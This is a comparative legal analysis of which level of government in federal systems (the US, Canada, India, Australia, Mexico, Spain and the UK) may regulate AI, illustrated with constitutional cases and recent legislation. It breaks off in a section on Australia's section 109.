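In 2018, under a 2017 act, Wales moved to a reserved-powers model like Scotland's, which lets it legislate on any subject not reserved to the UK Parliament. Previously, a bill that involved two subjects could be within Wales's powers because one of them was devolved, but now it can fall outside them because one is reserved. Employment is reserved, so the new list of reserved subjects had to include an exception for farm wages to let the Welsh system continue.

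### Commerce and public safety in the United States

American courts seldom need a doctrine like double aspect, because only Congress is limited to powers listed in the Constitution. The states have a general authority, called the police power, to protect health, safety and welfare. Congress relies mostly on its power over commerce between the states, which the Supreme Court reads broadly. In 1942 the Court let Congress limit the wheat that a farmer grew for his own animals, since many farmers doing the same would affect the national price. The Court sets limits when the activity isn't economic, as in 1995, when it struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools.

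Federal and state governments both regulate robotaxis. Federal regulators set safety standards for the design of cars, while states license drivers, write traffic law and decide whether a company may carry passengers without a human at the wheel. Both could also regulate frontier models. Training a model and selling access to it across the country are commerce, which Congress can regulate, and preventing mass casualties is a matter of safety, which states can regulate, so each could enact a frontier safety law without exceeding its powers.

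Disputes over overlapping powers therefore tend to be about which law gives way. Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange, sells contracts that pay out depending on the outcome of events, including sports matches. Many states regard this as unlicensed gambling. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi Case* that two associations of gaming regulators told the US Supreme Court that federal law shields a Kalshi contract from state law in New Jersey, while the same contract is subject to state law elsewhere. The appeals courts have divided on the question, according to Law360's *Prediction Markets' High Court Clash Looks More Imminent*. The dispute is over whether Congress has displaced the states' gambling laws, not whether the states have the power to make them.

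### India's dispute over online gaming

India's national government may lack the power to legislate on gambling. Entry 34 of the constitution's State List is "betting and gambling", and Parliament cannot normally make laws on subjects in that list. Both levels of government have banned games such as rummy and poker that people play for money on their phones.

The states acted first, with Tamil Nadu and Karnataka passing bans in 2021 and Tamil Nadu passing another in 2022. Indian courts have distinguished games of skill from games of chance since 1957, and the companies argued that rummy and poker were games of skill and so not gambling. The two states' high courts agreed and struck down the bans, and the states appealed to the Supreme Court.

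The government introduced a bill on 20 August 2025, before the result, and it became law two days later. *The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*, published on India Code, makes it a crime to offer any online game played for stakes, "irrespective of whether such game is based on skill, chance, or both". The maximum penalty for a first offence is three years in prison and a fine of ten million rupees. Advertising these games and processing payments for them are separate offences, while e-sports and social games without stakes remain legal. The Act came into force on 1 May 2026.

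In the preamble, Parliament justified a national law by pointing to operators who work from abroad, get around state rules and exploit differences between states. It said it was expedient for the national government "to assume legislative competence over the online gaming sector". The Australian judges of 1951 would not have accepted that declaration as proof of legislative power, and the Act does not identify the constitutional entry on which it rests.

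In a later affidavit, dated 25 November 2025, the government relied on Entry 31 of the Union List, which covers telephones, broadcasting and similar communications, and on Entry 97, the residual power, according to *Online Gaming Ecosystem Tied to Drugs, Hawala and Terror Financing*. It blamed state laws for "regulatory chaos" and put players' losses at nearly 200 billion rupees a year. The government had repeatedly told the Supreme Court in a tax case that betting and gambling belonged to the states, but it changed its submissions after the Act passed, according to Storyboard18's *Govt alters stand before SC, asserts Union authority over online gaming*.

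Both entries have weaknesses. The residual power doesn't apply if online money games count as betting, which the State List already covers. The communications argument may cover too many activities. In the states' appeal, Karnataka answered a similar argument from the gaming companies by pointing out that people also shop and file police complaints online. If using the internet turned an activity into communications, much of the State and Concurrent Lists would be redundant, according to Storyboard18's *Online format can't shield games from regulation, Karnataka argues in SC*. Law and Other Things' *Federalism in the Platform Age* raises the same concern about ride-hailing, online education and local healthcare. Verma (2026), in *Challenging The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*, applies the pith and substance test and concludes that the Act is gambling regulation, whatever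 technology the players use.

The national side can reasonably reply that some of the harms cross state borders, and that a state can do little about a website run from another country. Indian judges have also accepted that one activity can have several aspects. In 1989, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a national tax on spending in expensive hotels, although taxes on luxuries belonged to the states.

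On 27 May 2026 the Supreme Court decided the states' appeals in their favour. Two judges held that anyone who stakes money on an uncertain outcome is betting, even if the game requires skill or is played online. They relied on a 1949 debate in the assembly that wrote the constitution, in which T.T. Krishnamachari explained that the states could use this entry to ban rummy for money. The ruling also gave the states a second basis, "public order", according to SCC Online's *Betting on games of skill is gambling, not business* (2026). The judges read that phrase to include public safety and public health if the law is closely connected to the harm, and they cited addiction, debt and suicides linked to online betting.

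The Court did not rule on the national Act. Supreme Court Observer's *From Skill to Stakes* argues that the decision weakens the national government's claim to jurisdiction because it treats betting as a subject for the states alone. The decision also weakens the companies' other argument against the Act, since the judges held that the constitutional freedom of trade does not protect betting. The companies' best argument against the national ban is now that rummy is gambling, after they spent years arguing that it was not.

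The challenge to the Act has moved slowly. Judges and lawyers briefly debated Parliament's competence in court on 11 December 2025 (Marketing Mind, *Supreme Court Debates Parliament's Competence Over Online Gaming Act*, 2025). On 5 August 2026 the Court agreed to give the petitions a final hearing and told the parties to complete their written arguments (SahilOnline, *SC to hear pleas challenging new online gaming law*, 2026). The dispute over the state bans is closer to settled, since the Court has refused to review its May ruling (Tupikova, *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions*, 2026).

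The judges can uphold some parts of the national Act and strike down others. The ban on processing payments might survive even if the general ban did not, because banking is on the Union List, and the power to block websites is arguably about communications. The general ban matters most for AI because nearly all AI services reach their users over the internet. If regulating a service delivered online is enough to make a law a communications law, Parliament could regulate a diagnostic tool in a state hospital on the same basis as a rummy app.

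### Regional and local powers over AI

A government with no specific power over AI can still regulate it through its other powers. In April 2025 Galicia, an autonomous community in north-western Spain, passed a law on how its administration and public bodies design, buy and use AI systems. The law also includes measures to promote AI in the region. Its main rules are based on Galicia's power to organise its own administration. The Spanish state sets the basic rules for all public administrations, and the European Union's AI Act applies to public bodies that use AI, so a single system in a Galician government office may be subject to regional, national and EU rules.

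This power lets Galicia influence companies that want to sell to its public sector, because they have to meet its conditions. It does not let Galicia impose safety duties on a developer that has no connection to that public sector.

Local governments in the United States can influence AI through their control of land use. States usually let cities and counties decide what people may build and where, including the data centres that train and run AI models, which are very large buildings that need electricity and often water. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry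 won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

These measures regulate buildings, not the behaviour of models. A developer refused in one county can build in another, so a single vote has little effect on AI, though many such votes could make computing power scarcer or more expensive. SB 53's ban on local frontier safety rules does not prevent a Californian city from refusing a data centre. But American cities get their authority from their state, so a state that wanted data centres could take the decision away from them.

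### Two versions of the sample law

Suppose a state enacts the sample law and the national legislature then enacts the same text. In the United States and Australia, both versions would probably be valid. States in both countries can legislate without a listed power, while Congress could rely on its power over interstate commerce and the Australian Parliament on its power over corporations. In Canada, a province could defend its version as business regulation. The federal version would face the difficulties of basing a regulatory scheme on the criminal law power, but if courts upheld it, *Multiple Access* suggests that the two could operate side by side.

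India is harder to predict. A state could now invoke the Supreme Court's broad reading of public order. But the judges in the gaming case had evidence that betting had already harmed people, while the sample law mostly addresses disasters that have not happened, so a court might find its connection to public order too remote. Parliament would have a stronger claim than it has over gaming, because the State List includes betting but not the training of AI models.

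The sample law's validity would be in serious doubt in Scotland and Wales, because it touches on matters reserved to the UK Parliament, and in Spain, because Galicia's power over its own offices would not authorize it.

In most other places, exclusive jurisdiction over AI is the exception, and lawyers will spend more time on conflicts between valid laws than on whether a legislature had the power to act. If Congress passed a frontier safety law, a developer who wanted to escape SB 53 would do better to argue that the federal law had displaced it than that California had no power to enact it.

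## Moving a subject to the national level because of its scale

When no national power covers an activity, a national government often argues that the problem has become too large for the states to manage. It can put that argument to the courts, sign a treaty, or seek a constitutional amendment. The US Congress and the Australian Parliament seldom need to persuade judges about scale, because their powers over commerce and corporations already cover most of the economy. Canadian judges read the federal trade power narrowly, so they have had to work out in detail when the size of a problem justifies national control.

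### Canada's national concern test

The national concern doctrine is one branch of Parliament's power over peace, order and good government. It covers matters that are inherently national because they go beyond what the provinces can handle. Judges have accepted only a few, including aviation, the dumping of waste at sea and nuclear energy. In 1976 a majority of the Supreme Court refused to add inflation. Justice Beetz reasoned that inflation was a bundle of many subjects, a large part of them provincial. Courts would probably raise the same objection to "artificial intelligence" as a whole.

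The Court restated the doctrine in *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021). A 2018 federal statute had created a charge on fuels and a separate price on emissions from large industrial plants. The federal cabinet could impose them only in provinces that had no carbon price or one that was too weak. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged the statute in their courts of appeal, and only Alberta won. The Supreme Court upheld the statute six to three.

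Chief Justice Wagner wrote for the majority. He identified the statute's subject as setting minimum national standards for the price of greenhouse gas emissions, and he held that the federal government must prove three things with evidence:

1. The matter is important enough to the whole country for the doctrine to be worth considering.
2. The matter is single, distinctive and indivisible. It must differ in kind from provincial matters, and the provinces must be unable to deal with it.
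3. The effect on provincial powers is acceptable when weighed against the harm that would follow if Parliament could not act.

The majority readily found the matter important enough, because it regarded carbon pricing as critical to the response to an "existential threat to human life". It also found the matter distinctive, because greenhouse gases are a precisely identifiable type of pollutant that crosses borders, and pricing is only one way of reducing them. The statute made companies pay for emissions without regulating how they ran their plants.

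Provincial inability is the most demanding part of the test, and it has three conditions. The provinces, acting alone or together, must lack the constitutional power to pass such a law. Leaving out one province must jeopardise the scheme in the others. One province's failure to act must also have grave consequences outside its borders. A serious risk of future harm meets this last condition, but the extra cost and inefficiency of overlapping rules do not.

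Several provinces had already priced carbon, but the majority still considered the provinces unable to deal with the problem themselves, because no province can bind another and any province can leave a joint scheme whenever it likes. Between 2005 and 2016, rising emissions in Alberta and Saskatchewan cancelled out most of the cuts made in Ontario, Quebec and other provinces.

Under the federal law, the provinces could still design their own carbon pricing systems, and the federal price would apply nowhere if every province's system were strict enough. The majority also accepted that both levels of government could legislate on carbon pricing under the double aspect doctrine, and that the federal law would prevail in a conflict.

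### The dissenters' objection

Justices Brown, Rowe and Côté wrote separate reasons. Justice Brown thought that the statute was about reducing emissions by changing how people and industries behave within a province, and that this came under provincial powers such as property and civil rights. In his view, the phrase "minimum national standards" added nothing, because Parliament could attach it to any provincial subject. Justice Rowe agreed and stressed that the power over peace, order and good government is a last resort, for matters that no listed power covers. Both feared that provinces would be free to legislate only as long as the federal government approved of the results.

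The majority's finding of provincial inability depended on its description of the matter as a minimum national carbon price. Provinces can price carbon, but by definition they cannot set a binding national minimum. Canada Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court of Canada Finds the Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act Constitutional* observes that the description of the Act as a pricing floor "goes hand-in-hand" with the finding of inability. If judges also described hospital waiting times or school curricula as matters of minimum national standards, the inability condition would be met automatically. The requirement of grave consequences outside the province would then be the main limit on federal power. It would probably be enough, since a poor curriculum in Manitoba does little harm in Nova Scotia.

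Justice Côté's objection was narrower. She accepted the majority's version of the test, as *Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test* notes, but thought the statute gave cabinet so much discretion that it set no real standard. A future AI law could face the same objection if it follows AIDA, the failed federal AI bill, which also left its most important definitions to later regulations.

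According to Torys' *Supreme Court upholds Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021), the restated test lets Parliament legislate on matters that courts had treated as provincial. The majority told judges to apply the doctrine with great caution because a finding of national concern is permanent. For example, the federal government cut the consumer fuel charge to zero in April 2025, but Parliament still has the power to set a national minimum price.

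### The general trade test

Canada's federal power over trade and commerce has two branches, one covering trade between provinces and with other countries and the other covering trade that affects the country as a whole. The first does not let Parliament set standards for local sales. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court struck down federal rules on grades of farm produce, such as "Canada Extra Fancy", as they applied to apples sold within a province.

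The leading case on this general branch is *General Motors v City National Leasing* (1989). City National Leasing, which leased fleets of cars, sued General Motors for giving its competitors better financing terms. It relied on a federal competition statute that let companies sue for losses caused by unfair pricing. General Motors replied that lawsuits between companies are a provincial matter. The Court upheld the statute, and Chief Justice Dickson listed five signs that a law is valid under the general branch:

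- it is part of a general regulatory scheme;
- a regulatory agency continuously oversees the scheme;
- it concerns trade as a whole and not a particular industry;
- the provinces, alone or together, could not constitutionally enact it;
- leaving out one province would jeopardise the scheme elsewhere.

The list is a guide, so a law does not have to meet every item. The first two conditions of provincial inability in the national concern test come from the last two items. Competition law met all five. A cartel can operate in several provinces at once, and a province with weak rules could shelter companies that harm customers in the others.

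The federal government relied on this test when it proposed a single national regulator for securities, such as shares and bonds. Each province had its own regulator, and Ottawa argued that securities markets had become national and international. In *Reference re Securities Act* (2011), the Supreme Court's nine judges unanimously found the proposed statute invalid. They accepted that some of its aims were truly national, such as controlling risks that spread through the whole financial system. But most of the statute dealt with the everyday regulation of contracts, dealers and advisers, which the provinces had done for decades and had the power to continue. Administrative Law Matters' *Regulatory Authority in Canada*, a blog post, quotes the Court's complaint that the proposed Act "descends into the detailed regulation of all aspects of trading in securities".

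The government had also weakened its case by letting provinces choose whether to join, which suggested that leaving one out would not jeopardise the scheme. Ottawa later proposed a cooperative scheme, which the Court upheld in 2018.

The blog post concludes that Parliament has no role in regulating even a Canada-wide industry unless there is a "constitutional gap", a term the Court did not define. That may be too pessimistic, since the Court suggested in 2011 that a narrower statute on risks to the financial system could have been valid. In both the securities and carbon pricing cases, the Court looked for a part of the problem that only a national law could solve and checked whether the statute was limited to that part. It found that only the carbon pricing statute was.

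### Catastrophic risk and hiring software

Suppose Parliament passes two laws. One is the sample law, which covers catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. The other requires any company that uses software to screen job applicants to test it for bias against women, ethnic minorities and other groups.

Both subjects are probably important enough to pass the first step of the national concern test, but the sample law does better on distinctiveness. It defines its subject by a number of computing operations and a list of disasters, much as the carbon pricing statute used particular gases, and it leaves alone nearly everything else people do with AI. The comparison isn't exact, because scientists can measure how much a tonne of methane warms the planet, but nobody can calculate how much danger an extra computing operation adds. A definition based on computing power could also go out of date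 if smaller models became equally dangerous.

Provincial human rights codes already prohibit bias in hiring by most employers. Software can spread the same bias to thousands of workplaces, but the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a problem's spread across Canada does not make it a federal matter. Parliament can already regulate hiring by banks, airlines, telecommunications companies and other federally regulated employers, which employ about 6 per cent of Canadian workers.

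Provincial inability also separates the two subjects. A province could pass the sample law for developers within its reach, but it could not stop a developer from moving to a province without such a law. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would not stop at the provincial border, so the consequences elsewhere could be grave. By contrast, if Manitoba ignored bias in hiring software, the harm would fall mostly on applicants for jobs in Manitoba, and Ontario's rules would work as well as before. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in public job advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants. Software companies might reasonably prefer one national rule to ten provincial ones, but the Court has ruled out mere inefficiency as a reason for federal jurisdiction.

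The hiring law would also take more power from the provinces than the sample law would, because employment is one of the largest subjects they regulate. The sample law would affect a few companies that no province has traditionally regulated.

The strongest argument against a federal frontier safety law is that the largest developers are mostly in the United States. A Canadian law might do little to prevent a disaster, and no province is currently a refuge for companies avoiding another province's rules. The provinces that opposed carbon pricing similarly argued that Canada produces a small share of the world's emissions. The majority rejected that argument because every country's emissions add to the harm. That reasoning fits AI less well, because a single model could cause a catastrophe without Canada contributing to it. Ottawa would do better to emphasise models that people in Canada develop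 or use, and to show that a province would struggle to enforce its rules against a foreign company.

The federal government would also need evidence that the danger is real. The Court accepts a serious risk of future harm, but the scientific record on AI disasters is much shorter than the one on climate change. Nuclear energy may be the better precedent, because the main concern there is also a rare accident that could affect several provinces at once.

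Neither AI law would fit easily under the general trade test. The sample law applies to a particular industry, while the test requires a law about trade as a whole. A law covering every use of AI in business would avoid that problem, but it would regulate the everyday conduct of companies, as the securities statute did. The hiring law shares the securities statute's weakness, because the provinces already regulate employment and have the power to keep doing so.

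### Treaties as a source of national power

Under Canada's national concern test, an international agreement on a subject is one piece of evidence that the subject goes beyond the provinces. In some other countries, a treaty can itself extend the national legislature's power.

In the American example, Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds in 1913, and two federal courts held it unconstitutional because game belonged to the states. In 1916 the United States made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the same birds, and Congress then passed a new statute to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing the statute. In *Missouri v Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled for Holland, seven to two. Justice Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass the laws needed to carry it out, even if it could not have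 passed them without the treaty. He also argued that the scale of the problem required national action, because a state could not protect birds that were only passing through.

*Missouri v Holland* still stands, though some judges dislike it. In 2014 the Court heard an appeal by Carol Anne Bond, who had spread toxic chemicals on the car, door and mailbox of her husband's lover. Prosecutors had charged her under the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Court held that the statute didn't cover an ordinary local assault, which let it overturn her conviction without reconsidering that decision. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have rejected Holmes's reasoning.

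Australia's constitution gives its Parliament power over "external affairs". In 1983 Tasmania was building a hydroelectric dam that would have flooded part of a wilderness on the World Heritage List. The federal Parliament had no listed power over the environment, but Australia had joined the World Heritage Convention, so Parliament passed a law to stop the dam. In the *Tasmanian Dam* case, the High Court upheld the main prohibition by four to three. The majority held that Parliament can pass a law to carry out a treaty on any subject if the law is appropriate and adapted to that purpose. Chief Justice Gibbs, dissenting, warned that this would leave federal power almost unlimited, because countries can make a treaty on almost any subject.

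Article 253 of India's constitution expressly lets Parliament make any law needed to carry out an international agreement, even on a subject in the State List.

In 1935 Canada's Parliament passed laws on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages to carry out international labour conventions. In the *Labour Conventions* case (1937), the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council struck them down because employment was a provincial subject. The federal government can sign a treaty, but if the treaty requires new legislation, the legislature with power over the subject has to pass it. Otherwise, Lord Atkin reasoned, the federal government could take over provincial subjects by making promises to foreign countries. The Supreme Court confirmed in the carbon pricing case that Parliament has no separate power to carry out treaties.

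### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed that day, as did Israel, Norway and several smaller European countries. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Switzerland signed in March. Australia and Mexico helped negotiate the convention but had not signed by then. Signing signals support, but a country takes on the obligations only when it ratifies.

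The convention requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, including equality, and to provide remedies for people whom the systems harm. Governments must apply its principles to their own use of AI, but they can choose to address the risks from private companies by other means. The convention does not apply to national defence, and it generally leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use.

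The convention therefore fits the hiring law better than the sample law. If Australia ratified it, the federal Parliament could use the external affairs power to prohibit biased hiring software, including in businesses that are not corporations. The convention would give much less support to rules on what a developer does inside its laboratory before releasing a model.

In the United States, the convention would add little to the broad commerce power that Congress already has, and ratifying it as a treaty would require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. In Canada, bias in hiring would stay mainly with the provinces even after ratification. This is an odd result, because bias is the AI problem that the convention deals with most directly and that fits the national concern test worst. The drafters expected such difficulties and allowed a federal country to limit its commitments to match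 its own division of powers, provided that the convention still binds the central government, which must then encourage the states or provinces to act.

In the European Union, by contrast, making laws on a subject strengthens the Union's power to make treaties on it. Once the Union has common rules, its member states can no longer make treaties that would affect those rules. The AI Act thus strengthened the Union's claim to negotiate on AI for all of them.

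### Amending the constitution

The clearest way to move a subject to the national level is to amend the constitution. In 1937 the Privy Council struck down Canada's federal unemployment insurance scheme, and in 1940, with every province's agreement, an amendment added unemployment insurance to Parliament's list of powers. Germany added nuclear energy to its list of federal powers in 1959, as its nuclear industry was beginning.

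Mexico may be the first federation to move AI to the national level because of its scale. Article 73 of its constitution does not list AI among the powers of Congress, and powers not given to Congress belong to the states, so a company could argue that a national AI law was invalid.

Legislators from government and opposition have proposed similar solutions. In September 2025 the deputy Daniel Murguía Lardizábal proposed changing section XVII of the article to cover AI and related technologies that create cognitive systems, according to the Cámara de Diputados (2025), the lower house of Congress. In the Senate, Sanmiguel Sánchez, of the opposition National Action Party, proposed amending the same section. In August 2026 Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of the governing Morena party in the lower house, proposed letting Congress pass laws on the "use and implementation" of AI systems, according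 to Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026). She said she wanted a single legal framework that would give certainty and protect rights without holding back innovation, according to La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026).

The phrase "use and implementation" in Jiménez's amendment clearly covers a hospital or an employer that adopts AI, but less clearly covers a company training a model. Read narrowly, the amendment would let Congress pass the hiring law but leave its power to pass the sample law in doubt. Murguía's version names the technology itself, so it would be a safer basis for a frontier safety law.

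Some Mexican lawyers think no amendment is necessary. Since 2013, section XVII has covered information and communication technologies. An article from the magazine *Proceso*, reprinted in Calibre800's *COMO REGULAR LA IA??* (2026), argues that this phrase already includes AI, just as the federal power over commerce came to include online shopping. The article compares a state AI law to a state law on the television signal people receive at home, and warns that separate state laws could create 32 definitions, 32 authorities and 32 systems of penalties. On this view, the states could still punish people who use AI to commit crimes.

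The argument is plausible for rules on models but weaker for rules on their use, because the federal power over information technology has not brought every job done on a computer under federal jurisdiction. An amendment would remove much of the uncertainty, but it might imply that section XVII did not cover AI before.

Mexicans also disagree about what kind of law should follow. A federal law regulates a subject that belongs to the national level, while a "general law" divides a shared subject among federal, state and municipal governments. Jiménez wants a general law and would consult the state legislatures on it. *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México* (Flores Alcántara, 2026) also favours one. The *Proceso* article objects that a general law can only divide a subject that the constitution already treats as shared. If that is right, Jiménez's plan would need an amendment that provides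 for the states' role as well as letting Congress pass laws on AI.

The choice would affect a bill the Senate has already drafted. According to El Cronista, the bill would create a national AI authority, ban using AI to manipulate elections, and require state and municipal governments to train their staff to use AI ethically. A purely federal law could support the first two provisions more easily than the third.

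An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber of Congress and the approval of a majority of state legislatures. Morena and its allies have 364 deputies, 30 more than they need in the lower house, according to the consultancy Integralia (2026). The states seem unlikely to block the amendment, even though it would take away some of their power. In October 2026 an unrelated amendment on the nationality of presidents and governors had the approval of 22 state legislatures, according to Cuarto Poder's *Reforma de nacionalidad es avalada por 22 congresos*.

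The delay so far has more to do with priorities than with votes. In July 2026 Ricardo Monreal, who leads Morena's deputies, promised to make AI regulation a priority in the next session (Vázquez, 2026, *Ricardo Monreal anuncia regulación de inteligencia artificial como prioridad legislativa*). In mid-September his party was still waiting for the constitutional reform before regulating AI in politics (La República, 2026, *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial*). The four bills that the lower house put first in early October dealt with land registries, customs, electronic payments and copyright, and did not include the AI amendment (Gómez, 2026, *Una semana clave para la innovación y las libertades*).

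## What happens when national and state laws conflict

By the time a national legislature uses its power over AI, some states will probably have AI laws of their own. Companies then have to follow both sets of rules. If they can't, or if the national legislature didn't want them to, a court has to decide which law applies.

A valid national law nearly always prevails, so a state defending its own law will often start by challenging the national law's validity. Countries differ mainly in what they count as a conflict. Canadian judges usually find no conflict if a company can obey both laws, but in Germany a national statute can end the states' power over a subject even if the two laws agree.

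### Preemption in the United States

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes valid federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Lawyers divide preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, into four forms: express, field, impossibility and obstacle. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, by the law firm Manatt, says a president's executive order does not displace state law on its own.

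Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, stops states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, points out that this left much to the states, including liability for damaged luggage and the zoning of land around airports. Lawyers argue mostly about what the words of such a clause cover.

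If a federal statute has no clause expressly preempting state law, or if the clause does not cover the state law, judges can still infer preemption. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that states may not regulate it. A state law in that field is invalid even if it repeats the federal rule word for word.

Impossibility preemption applies when nobody can obey both the federal and the state law. In the early 1960s California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8 per cent oil, while federal rules used picking date and size to define when Florida avocados were ripe. The Supreme Court upheld California's law in 1963 because Florida growers could leave the fruit on the tree until it met both standards. The Court explained that federal law would have preempted California's if the federal rules had banned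 avocados with more than 7 per cent oil.

The Court has since made impossibility easier to prove, in cases about generic drug makers. *Federal Preemption* (Sykes and Vanatko, 2019), a primer for members of Congress, explains that a company may succeed even if it could have asked the federal government for permission to comply with state law or stopped selling the product.

Obstacle preemption overrides a state law that would defeat what Congress was trying to achieve, even if a company could obey both the state and federal laws. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had no airbag and sued Honda for not fitting one. Federal rules at the time deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, so that airbags would arrive gradually. Honda could have fitted an airbag without breaking those rules. But in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for Honda, five to four, because a duty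 to fit airbags would have removed the choice that federal regulators wanted carmakers to have. States therefore could not require more than the federal rule did.

Judges normally start by assuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, unless its purpose to do so is clear. This assumption helps a state defend a frontier AI safety law, but not much against a detailed federal statute on the same risks.

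### The nuclear power cases

Nuclear power is probably the closest American precedent for frontier AI, because Congress wants to promote both industries and both carry the risk of a rare disaster. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies and gave a federal agency control of radiation safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now does that job. The states kept their powers to decide whether they needed new power stations, where companies could build them and what electricity should cost.

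In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. No such method existed. Reactors were storing spent fuel in pools of water, and some might have to shut down if the pools filled up. Two utilities sued, but all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court let the ban stand in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (*PG&E*, 1983).

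The utilities had argued that California was regulating in a field reserved for the federal government. Justice White agreed that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", and wrote that the Court would have struck down a ban adopted for safety reasons. But California had given an economic reason. A committee of its legislature had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". A utility that could not dispose of its used fuel faced unpredictable costs, and the state had authority over electricity costs. White accepted this explanation and declined to look for a hidden motive. He wrote that legislators vote for the same statute for different reasons, and that states could have blocked each new plant on economic grounds anyway.

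The other arguments against California's law also failed. A federal licence allows a company to build a reactor but does not require it to, so a company could obey both governments by not building. Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs", and it had left the states enough authority to slow or even stop construction for economic reasons. In 1982 the Senate approved wording that would have ended the dispute by declaring California's condition met, but the House removed it so that the new federal law would not preempt the state's.

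Justices Blackmun and Stevens agreed with the result but thought a state should also be able to ban new nuclear plants for safety reasons. Oddly, under the majority's approach, the same ban can be valid if legislators justify it on economic grounds but invalid if they justify it by the danger of radiation.

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the problem in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). Virginia banned uranium mining soon after the country's largest known uranium deposit was discovered under Coles Hill. Making nuclear fuel starts with mining the ore. A mill then extracts the uranium and leaves radioactive waste that must be stored. The federal commission regulates milling and waste storage but not mining on private land. The mining company claimed that Virginia distrusted the federal safety rules and had banned mining only to prevent the milling and storage that would follow.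 Virginia accepted that claim for the sake of argument at this early stage of the case.

Six justices upheld the ban, but they split into two groups of three:

- Justice Gorsuch, with Thomas and Kavanaugh, wrote that field preemption generally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it". If motives counted, lawyers would question legislators under oath, legislators would hide their reasons, and courts might uphold one state's law and strike down another's identical one.
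- Justice Ginsburg, with Sotomayor and Kagan, thought motive irrelevant in this case because Congress had left private mining unregulated. She accepted that it might matter in others and thought Gorsuch's warnings went too far.
- Chief Justice Roberts, with Breyer and Alito, dissented. He argued that a state must not use a power it has in order to control a field it has lost. Otherwise a state that wanted to keep out a nuclear facility could deny it police protection, firefighters and rubbish collection, as one state had already tried to do.

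SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* notes that the decision left the role of motive unclear. Six of the nine justices, however, accepted that motive matters at least sometimes.

Gorsuch also criticised obstacle preemption. He wrote that only the text Congress enacted can displace state law, and that judges should not enforce purposes Congress left out of the text. Ginsburg saw no reason to question the doctrine. If a majority adopted Gorsuch's view, Congress would need to write any ceiling on state AI laws into the statute.

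If Congress put a federal agency in full control of frontier model safety, the sample law would be preempted whatever its sponsors' motives, because its text regulates how developers manage catastrophic risk. Under the same federal law, a state ban on new data centres would be harder to judge. *PG&E* would support the ban if legislators justified it by the cost of electricity. If they had made speeches about losing control of AI, a developer could rely on Roberts's argument, and the state would reply that construction, like mining, was never in the federal field.

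A federal statute on frontier AI safety would be less likely to displace state laws on other uses of AI. Bullock observes that courts rarely define a field so broadly that it covers a whole technology, and that many state laws on nuclear plants survived the Atomic Energy Act. He thinks such a statute might reasonably displace state laws on frontier safety but not those on self-driving cars.

### Paramountcy in Canada

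Canadian courts do not recognise field preemption. They find a conflict in only two situations.

One kind of conflict is an outright contradiction, where, as Justice Dickson wrote in *Multiple Access*, "one enactment says 'yes' and the other says 'no'". The insider trading rules in that case did not contradict each other because they were duplicates. Courts allow a province to be stricter than Parliament, since a company can obey both laws by following the stricter one.

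The other situation resembles American obstacle preemption. A federal statute let people who weren't lawyers represent clients for a fee at immigration hearings, while British Columbia reserved such work for lawyers. An adviser could have obeyed both laws by qualifying as a lawyer or working for free. But in 2001 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the provincial rule would have frustrated Parliament's aim of giving immigrants a cheaper and more accessible choice.

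However, the Court has interpreted federal purposes narrowly. In 2005 it upheld a Saskatchewan law that banned tobacco displays wherever children could enter, even though a federal law allowed shops to display tobacco. It reasoned that Parliament had merely refrained from banning displays and had not given shopkeepers a right to them. A federal AI law that left developers free to do something would therefore not stop a province from forbidding it, unless Parliament had shown that it wanted developers to have that freedom.

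A provincial provision overridden by a federal law becomes inoperative only to the extent of the conflict, and it takes effect again if Parliament repeals the federal law.

### Australia's section 109

Section 109 of the Australian constitution makes a state law invalid to the extent that it is inconsistent with a federal law. The High Court reads "inconsistent" much more broadly than Canadian judges read "conflict".

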